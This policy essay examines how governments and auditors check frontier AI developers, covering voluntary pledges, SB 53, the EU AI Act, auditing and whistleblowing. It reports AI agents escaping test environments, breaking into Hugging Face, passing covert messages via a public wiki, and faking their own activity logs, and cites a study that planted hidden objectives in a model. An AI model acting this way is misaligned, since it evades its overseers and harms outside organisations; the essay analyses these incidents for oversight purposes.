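| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls | The companies "agreed" |
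| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do this |

The board meeting is only an aim. The other three are firm commitments, although no statute requires the companies to keep them. They are also modest. A company could meet both December deadlines by hiring an auditor and announcing a process, even if neither the audit nor the process had begun. The January standards could be more useful, but only if they are specific enough for an auditor to determine that a company has failed to meet them.

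Britain obtained its own promises at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reported the agreement on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

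### When a promise becomes expensive

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that companies will break them when keeping them costs too much. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model with a certain flaw, then finds that flaw shortly before release. Fixing it would delay the release by two months and cost the developer $400 million. If the developer releases the model anyway, there is a 30% chance that outsiders find out and the company loses $500 million in business. The expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.3 × $500 million = $150 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

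A law would not necessarily change that decision. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of SB 53, would raise the expected loss by only $300,000. A fine of $1 billion would raise it by $300 million, to $450 million, and the developer would do better to wait. The law's effect therefore depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery, and damage to a developer's reputation can cost it much more than a small fine.

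The record of past voluntary commitments is mixed. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained commitments on security testing, information sharing and ways to identify AI-generated content. After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company that didn't say yes may still have kept its commitments. The same article cites a review by MIT Technology Review that found progress on testing and cybersecurity, with more work needed on public reporting of what models can do. Companies may have done some of this without the pledges, so it is hard to know how much the pledges achieved.

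Companies sometimes accept a cost without a legal order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a version of its Mythos model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave up sales by first limiting the model to a group of partners. When it later planned to widen access, the White House objected, so the continued restriction was no longer purely the company's choice.

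Supporters of voluntary cooperation think three pressures can replace formal penalties. The first is reputation. Businesses that build on a model may prefer a developer that lets the government test its models, since they could suffer if the model later proves dangerous. But these businesses need to know which companies took part and what the tests found, which is difficult because the framework is unpublished and the American centre has been silent. The accord could help if the companies publish their auditors' findings.

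The government can also apply pressure through procurement, because it is a large customer and can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't cooperate. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology. The label shows how much pressure a government can apply as a buyer. But the dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, which shows that officials can use their buying power to weaken a company's restrictions as well as to strengthen them.

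Finally, companies may cooperate to avoid stricter laws. The Next Web observed in May that the threat of such laws was weak while the administration preferred light regulation. California's proposals for mandatory audits and shutdown powers have since made the threat more credible, at least at state level.

The federal government has also made threats that don't depend on legislation. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead Trump's new AI task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to Cato. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the task force's other leaders, so an official responsible for working with the industry also heads an agency that could punish it. Such threats make companies more likely to keep their promises,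 but they also make cooperation less voluntary. A company that agrees under this pressure has fewer legal protections than one that receives a formal demand under a statute.

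## Whether governments learn enough, and early enough

How much new power governments need depends partly on what they find out without it. Supporters of inspection think officials learn about dangerous behaviour late and incompletely. Supporters of voluntary cooperation can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins themselves, even though California's safety law didn't require it. The dates partly support both views.

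### Who knew what, and when

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face, which didn't yet know whose agents they were |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April onwards | Between 21 and 30 July | By 30 July, from Anthropic's public report |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Around 9 September, from an OpenAI email |

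Accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion give different dates because they cover different events. OpenAI dates it to 11–13 July, when its agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports Hugging Face's analysis, which starts on 9 July and counts more than 17,600 hacking actions.

Officials first heard about the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face. The company reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* adds that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agent's role on 20 July,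 told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. The summary of events in OpenAI's technical report mentions no separate notice to a government.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the software store that the test machines used. The managers responsible for incident response didn't see at the time how much the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI took that copy of Artifactory offline, fixed several weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

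A faster reporting deadline would have made much difference in only one of the three incidents in the table. If New York's 72-hour limit had already applied to any break-in by an agent, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion by 23 July, two days after it announced it. Anthropic published within nine days of starting its search, so officials would have heard at most a few days sooner. Under the same limit, Australia would have heard about the Medicare incident by 15 August instead of around 9 September. A law could have warned officials before agents broke into Hugging Face only if it had covered what OpenAI saw in May, on 27 June or on 5 July.

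The dates also don't show that either company concealed the incidents it later published. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, most of the delay came from not noticing the incident. But these incidents became public, and we can't infer from them how many others did not.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to known OpenAI addresses came to the site. The researchers who investigated inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The evidence about what the staff knew is circumstantial, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode and stayed silent from June until outsiders exposed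 it.

Politicians who wanted more detail depended on OpenAI's goodwill. According to Fortune (2026), the company first described the agents' secret messages in August at Black Hat, a security conference, after the organisers asked it to speak. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August asking for logs. OpenAI pointed him to its Black Hat presentation and had not released the logs by 2 September, when he called its reply insufficient in a second letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

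The outside review by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover the signals in May either. Fortune reports that it covered 7 to 13 July, while the San Francisco news site Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem, so their report can't establish whether the company should have acted sooner.

### Why California's law did not apply

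The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents took credentials, code and data, and they injured nobody.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The cause would fit, because the law includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the known harm was far below the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.
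- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again they injured nobody.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

Under the first three conditions, an agent could steal data from a thousand companies without triggering a report, as long as it hurt nobody and did no more than $1 billion in property damage.

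The fourth condition doesn't require a victim, so it comes closest to covering the July incident. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for tests doesn't clearly apply, because OpenAI was testing whether models could exploit security flaws, not whether they would deceive the company. The behaviour would also have to show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, a phrase the law doesn't define.

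Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He testified before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs on 26 August. His answer is clearly right for the first three conditions and debatable for the fourth. Under SB 53 the developer first decides whether to report, so the state may not learn about doubtful cases.

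It made no difference that one of the models was an unreleased prototype. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the drafters clearly expected some incidents to happen inside companies, but they set the harm threshold too high to cover this incident.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. SB 1047's yearly outside audits might also have exposed the weak isolation of OpenAI's test machines. But the state couldn't rely on yearly audits to learn of a break-in within days. Newsom's office replied that the state could update SB 53 as threats changed.

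Lawmakers had already narrowed SB 53 to win over its opponents. A California State Assembly analysis lists the changes, including tighter definitions and the removal of independent audits, which would not have begun until 2030. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends the result because it leaves companies room to experiment. The Office of Emergency Services also told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible, since the state would learn little about AI from a stolen laptop, but a law could exclude such thefts and still require a company to report attacks by its own agents on another company.

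On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed both of Wiener's bills, asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

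This wording has no minimum number of injuries or dollars, so it would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and the company whose database Claude entered. It fits the German wiki incident poorly, because agents can post messages on a public site without compromising anything confidential. It might also miss the takeover of Artifactory in June, which happened inside OpenAI's own systems. A regulator would have to argue that the same conduct *could* have led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, which might prevent such a takeover, but the state wouldn't necessarily learn of one that happened.

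### What the EU asked, and when

The EU had stronger powers than California, but it took months to ask detailed questions. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions.

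Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described these first requests publicly on 9 October. They covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside testing, and the monitoring of models in use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

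Reports disagree about when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on Friday, 6 November. The Commission may have contacted the companies in October and followed up with more detailed questions, or Bloomberg's sources may have conflated separate rounds of questions. Virkkunen's date is more reliable for the detailed questions because she gave it on the record within days. It is 108 days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

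The word "investigation" causes similar confusion. Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies, but by 4 December the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expected.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, as the AI Act requires. But her officials still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

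Her account suggests that a reporting duty is not enough. Companies were required to report and did file reports, but the regulator still missed cases. Her account only partly supports using inspectors, because they would have to search the records independently to find what the companies had missed.

### Whether the AI Act reaches models still in testing

The Commission may not have the power to punish what happened in July. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't apply to testing. On their reading, the Act never covered OpenAI's research prototype, because the company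 never meant to release it.

The other side can rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Given that duty, it is hard to argue that the law covers nothing that happens before a sale. Bloomberg's sources describe such a theory, under which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

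Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act still covers. The Commission could argue that a test fell under this exception once the agents entered another company's systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. That definition seems to fit a planned trial, such as one on a hospital ward, better than an unintended escape.

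The answer may differ between the two models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If that counted as placing the model on the EU market, GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer exempt in July. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different configuration from the one it sold, because the agents ran without the safeguards customers get. The Commission would find it harder to apply Article 55 to the research prototype, which was responsible for most of the intrusion. The article covers only models that meet the Act's definition, and a model that never reaches the market may never meet it. If the prototype's tests contributed to developing the models OpenAI does sell, the Commission could still ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks of that development.

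### Why internal deployment matters

The same uncertainty affects models that a company uses for its own work and may never sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that carry out "privileged tasks", including AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems that run them. This includes models that customers can also use.

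A model with this kind of access could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. If it did, customers might notice nothing until they used the successor. Reports published with each new release would also not cover much of this work.

Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments but doesn't specify what developers should disclose about the deployments themselves. They suggest a long list of questions about the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules, and give priority to four:

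- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in areas such as hacking?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The answers would be most useful when compared with earlier ones. If experts reviewed 90% of the changes in one report and 30% in the next, an official could ask why without seeing any of the changes. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators would get the details.

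The first of the four questions might have helped most with OpenAI. If the company had told regulators that it stops a test whenever agents start scanning its network, its decision to continue on 27 June would have broken a stated plan. But reports every 90 days are too infrequent to give prompt warning. A company that reported at the end of March and again at the end of June would have had its first chance to report the May signals about ten days before the break-in, and could have done so only if its staff had understood them by then.

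Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. They think developers have only a weak incentive to mislead, because they could later be embarrassed by a written claim. This seems optimistic when an accurate report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked for part of this at the federal level. On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on the group's framework, which would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group's August blueprint had called for quarterly reports on automated research. The new proposal came while the White House's task force, under Jay Clayton, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

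### Secrecy, security and false alarms

Companies have real reasons to keep some of this information private. A developer that reveals how much of its computing power goes to internal models may also reveal that it has started a new training run. Rivals might then speed up their own automated research for fear of falling behind. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help a hacker, and perhaps a misbehaving model, evade the monitoring.

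Charnock and colleagues think summaries and confidential reports can handle most of these risks. Confidential reporting keeps secrets from competitors, but hackers could still target the agency, as Wills acknowledges. California's SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's annual incident report to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. Officials might therefore know about a problem that the public, and even the legislature, can't read about.

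Wider reporting would also produce many false alarms. Suppose an automated filter had flagged one in every 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, including all four confirmed break-ins. It would have produced 4,810 alerts, with about 1,200 false ones for every break-in. If a small government office received them all, its staff would soon start ignoring them.

More alerts also don't guarantee better decisions. OpenAI's responders investigated a genuine warning on 27 June and let the test continue. An official who knew less about the company's systems could easily have agreed with them. Supporters of inspection can reply that the company loses research time if the test stops, while an official loses nothing.

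A narrow reporting rule might avoid much of the noise. It could require developers to report whenever an agent reaches the internet from a test environment meant to be sealed, or takes administrator control of a company system. According to OpenAI's chronology, this rule would have produced reports around 26 May and 5 July, both before the break-in. Outsiders can't tell whether it would also produce hundreds of trivial reports, because they don't know how often agents do these things without consequences.

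### Evidence that would settle the dispute

According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. If the report lists none for 2026, the year agents broke into Hugging Face, SB 53's definition of such incidents is too narrow to keep legislators informed. The Commission could also publish how many unreported incidents its questions uncovered. A handful would suggest that the reporting duty mostly works, while dozens would strengthen the case for inspectors who search the records themselves.

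OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. For each incident, it could tell regulators when it happened, when staff first saw evidence of it and when the company told the victim. Long gaps between the first two dates would mean that companies need better monitoring of their own agents, while long gaps between the last two would mean that they need a legal deadline for telling victims.

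None of these records would show whether officials would have used an early warning well. Researchers could test that by removing identifying details from OpenAI's alerts from May to July, mixing those alerts with ordinary ones from the same months, and asking experienced regulators to decide which tests to stop. If the regulators picked out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July without also stopping hundreds of harmless tests, governments would have a strong reason to demand such alerts. If they did no better than OpenAI's staff, earlier reporting alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face.

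## Who is able to check a developer's claims

The OpenAI staff who investigated the alert of 27 June knew the company's network better than any outsider could, yet they let the test continue. Access to logs, weights or employees is of little use to a checker who can't tell which signs matter. Government staff, independent auditors, and insiders willing to report what they see might all check a developer's claims. They differ in what they know, who pays them and what they risk by finding something embarrassing.

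### Government testers

The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff to use them. Before those powers took effect in August 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express put the whole office at around 125. The two figures may cover different kinds of staff, or people may have left.

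Christoph notes that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the AI Act, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the AI Office's safety and compliance units had a total of 71 people this summer and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. If all those posts are filled, the two units will have about 111 people, about 49 fewer than the recommended minimum. The real gap is probably wider, because the compliance unit also handles other parts of the Act.

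These people already have a lot to read. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first requests for information to the developers of some of the most advanced models and, separately, to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins. A panel of 60 independent scientists can advise the office, but somebody still has to run the tests.

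In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and others complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. To verify a test result, officials would have to run the same version of the model with the same tools and settings, then try other settings to see whether the developer had chosen ones that gave a favourable result. Officials would need engineers and hardware for this, as well as a legal right of access.

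Even a legal right to test a model may not be enough. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again.

The American centre, CAISSI, doesn't have that problem, but it is small and can test only what companies agree to show it. In October, the data company Scale published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Such partnerships help the centre do more with a small budget, but they also create conflicts of interest. Meta, for example, develops frontier models and bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

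The UK's AI Security Institute is the best funded of the three. It started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, says it has benefited from being free of much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, so governments are competing with each other and with the companies for testers.

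| | EU AI Office | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest size | 125 to 140 staff, about 40 of them in AI safety | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, going by the Associated Press' comparison with CAISSI |
| What it can test | Models on the EU market, with access to weights and internal systems | Models that companies volunteer, including unreleased ones without safeguards | Models that companies volunteer, including unreleased ones |
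| What it can't test | Perhaps not models that stay in research | Anything a company withholds | Anything a company withholds |

Government testers have advantages that private ones can't copy. Some can compel answers, some can use secret information about weapons and foreign hackers, and none needs a developer's fees. One example of government testing is the American car safety agency, which, as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. But the agency can buy its cars from a dealer, while a government that wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from the developer.

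Officials also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a model released or delayed. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Two White House officials had already been helping to manage the centre since about April, CNA reported. If a tester's superiors want a model on the market, the tester has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor whose client wants a good report.

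### Independent auditors

Private auditors could pay higher salaries than a government office and might grow faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which outside experts would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

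Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly judge only a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
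- **Levels 3 and 4** take still less for granted. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

So no audit available today can rule out that a developer is seriously misleading its auditor. The difference between levels 1 and 2 also matters. A level 1 audit of Mythos 5 could have confirmed its hacking scores without anyone noticing that some test machines were connected to the internet. A level 2 audit would have had a better chance of catching this, because the auditor would also have looked at how the company and its contractors run their tests.

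Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain work if auditing spreads, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI models or certify products. But the paper also acknowledges that the two highest levels are out of reach, which doesn't help to sell audits.

#### What auditors see and whom they tell

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine a model's internals, training and computing use, review company records, and interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Its board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary. An audit would expire if the facts behind it changed, for instance after a major update to the model.

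California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary verification system under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Verification organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Another new state law, AB 1405, adds a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

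According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one reflecting the best emerging practice. The signed version instead has the agency convene working groups to identify standards, so an auditor who starts in January may have no detailed state standard to apply. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as groundwork for audit requirements that will probably follow. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but audits are still voluntary for developers in California.

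Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could watch a test as it runs and ask an engineer about an odd result the same day, which a yearly auditor can't do. But the company would control the arrangement, while California at least sets conditions for independence.

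The pledges don't specify who picks the evaluators, how long they stay, or whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. METR and Redwood Research's agreement not to examine OpenAI's own investigation showed that such terms matter. Until the terms are public, outsiders can't judge how far either company has kept its promise. The White House accord's related promise to hire an external auditor isn't due until 31 December.

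#### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Most auditors work for the company they audit, and a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution every year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a state pollution regulator and 473 plants. Half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

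Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The incentive is the same in AI and may be stronger, because a firm that audits four frontier developers would lose a quarter of its clients if one left, while an auditor with hundreds of factory clients would barely notice the loss of one. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is dangerous, so two competent auditors can disagree. Random repeat checks would work better for factual claims, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or whether a test machine was offline. The experiment also changed several things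 at once, so we can't tell from it whether central payment would be enough without the repeat checks.

Brundage and colleagues want developers to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and they want auditors to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. In November, California recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

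The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can happen when a regulator delegates too much of its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's safety certification on its behalf. The aircraft's new software could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later found that the FAA had delegated so much that its oversight suffered, and that some of the Boeing employees acting for it had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

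SB 813's verification organisations would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, so the comparison fits California's self-written safety frameworks better. But the Boeing case still supports the objection that officials need their own expertise to judge private certifiers' work, because the FAA had certified aircraft for decades and still lost track of an important system.

### Whistleblowers

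An insider knows which documents an official should ask for. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages. A member of that team could have told an official then, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The official could have asked for the right logs instead of sending a general request and hoping the company understood what mattered.

Employees have often exposed corporate fraud that auditors and regulators missed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, 7%. The study covers only frauds that were discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all fraud each group catches. Also, while an accountant who sees a false invoice usually knows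 it is false, an engineer who sees an AI agent behaving strangely may not know whether the behavior is dangerous.

Speaking up is also risky. In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their jobs change significantly. AI companies can add financial pressure. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company.

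SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report concerns. It bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But these rules protect only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* describes them as covering contractors too, which seems to be wrong, since the state's November report recommends adding contractors.

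California's general whistleblower law protects an engineer outside the safety team if she reports something she reasonably believes breaks the law. This leaves a gap for practices that are dangerous but legal, which might include using a weak test environment that no agent has escaped yet.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. A worker punished for such a report could get the job back with double back pay, and companies couldn't make workers sign away these rights in an employment contract. The bill was still pending in early December 2026, and if Congress doesn't pass it before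 the session ends on 3 January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. In the EU, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays people for useful information. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. In healthcare, employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. A reward might persuade an engineer to risk a well-paid career, but it could also attract weak claims that take up officials' time.

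Companies can object that a worried employee may not know all the facts, or may leak information that helps a competitor or a hacker. The risk that an employee is missing facts is a good reason to have somebody competent investigate a report before acting on it. Confidential reporting to an official mostly solves the problem of leaks. Whistleblowers also can't reveal what nobody inside has noticed. Anthropic's staff believed that their test machines were offline, so even perfect legal protection would not have led any of them to give a warning.

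### How to tell whether checking works

A clean audit report is weak evidence, because it could mean either that the developer was careful or that the auditor was careless. Better evidence would be a list of the faults auditors found, showing whether the developer already knew about each one and how long it took to fix. Developers could publish the number and severity of the faults after fixing them, without telling attackers how to exploit them.

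Researchers can also test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to secretly exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find the fault. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, having only been able to use the model as a customer would. Four teams are a small sample, and they all knew there was something to find, which a real auditor wouldn't. Still, regulators could use the same exercise to decide which auditors to license and to test their own staff.

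The same method would work for a developer's records. Anthropic found four break-ins among 481 million transcripts. An auditor who read a random million of them would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a break-in. The auditor would learn more by adding 100 realistic records of fake break-ins and running the company's search again. If the search found 80 of them, it would probably miss about a fifth of similar real cases, so there would probably be about one more break-in beyond the four known. That estimate would be too low if real agents hide their tracks better than the fake ones.

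Finally, a regulator could send a second team to repeat a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If the second team kept finding serious problems the first had missed, the regulator would know it needed better auditors or a different way of paying them. It would also learn whether developers had fixed the faults the first team reported.

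## Whether the power to inspect should include the power to stop

If a second audit finds that a developer has not fixed a dangerous fault, American officials could publish the finding or sue over a broken promise. No US statute written for AI lets them halt the model in the meantime, whereas the EU can order a developer to withdraw a model. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several versions of a power to stop a model, and Anthropic drafted its own.

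### What a power to stop adds, and what it may cost

Supporters think monitoring a danger is of little use without the authority to intervene. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the federal government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had complained in June that the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 lacked "real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

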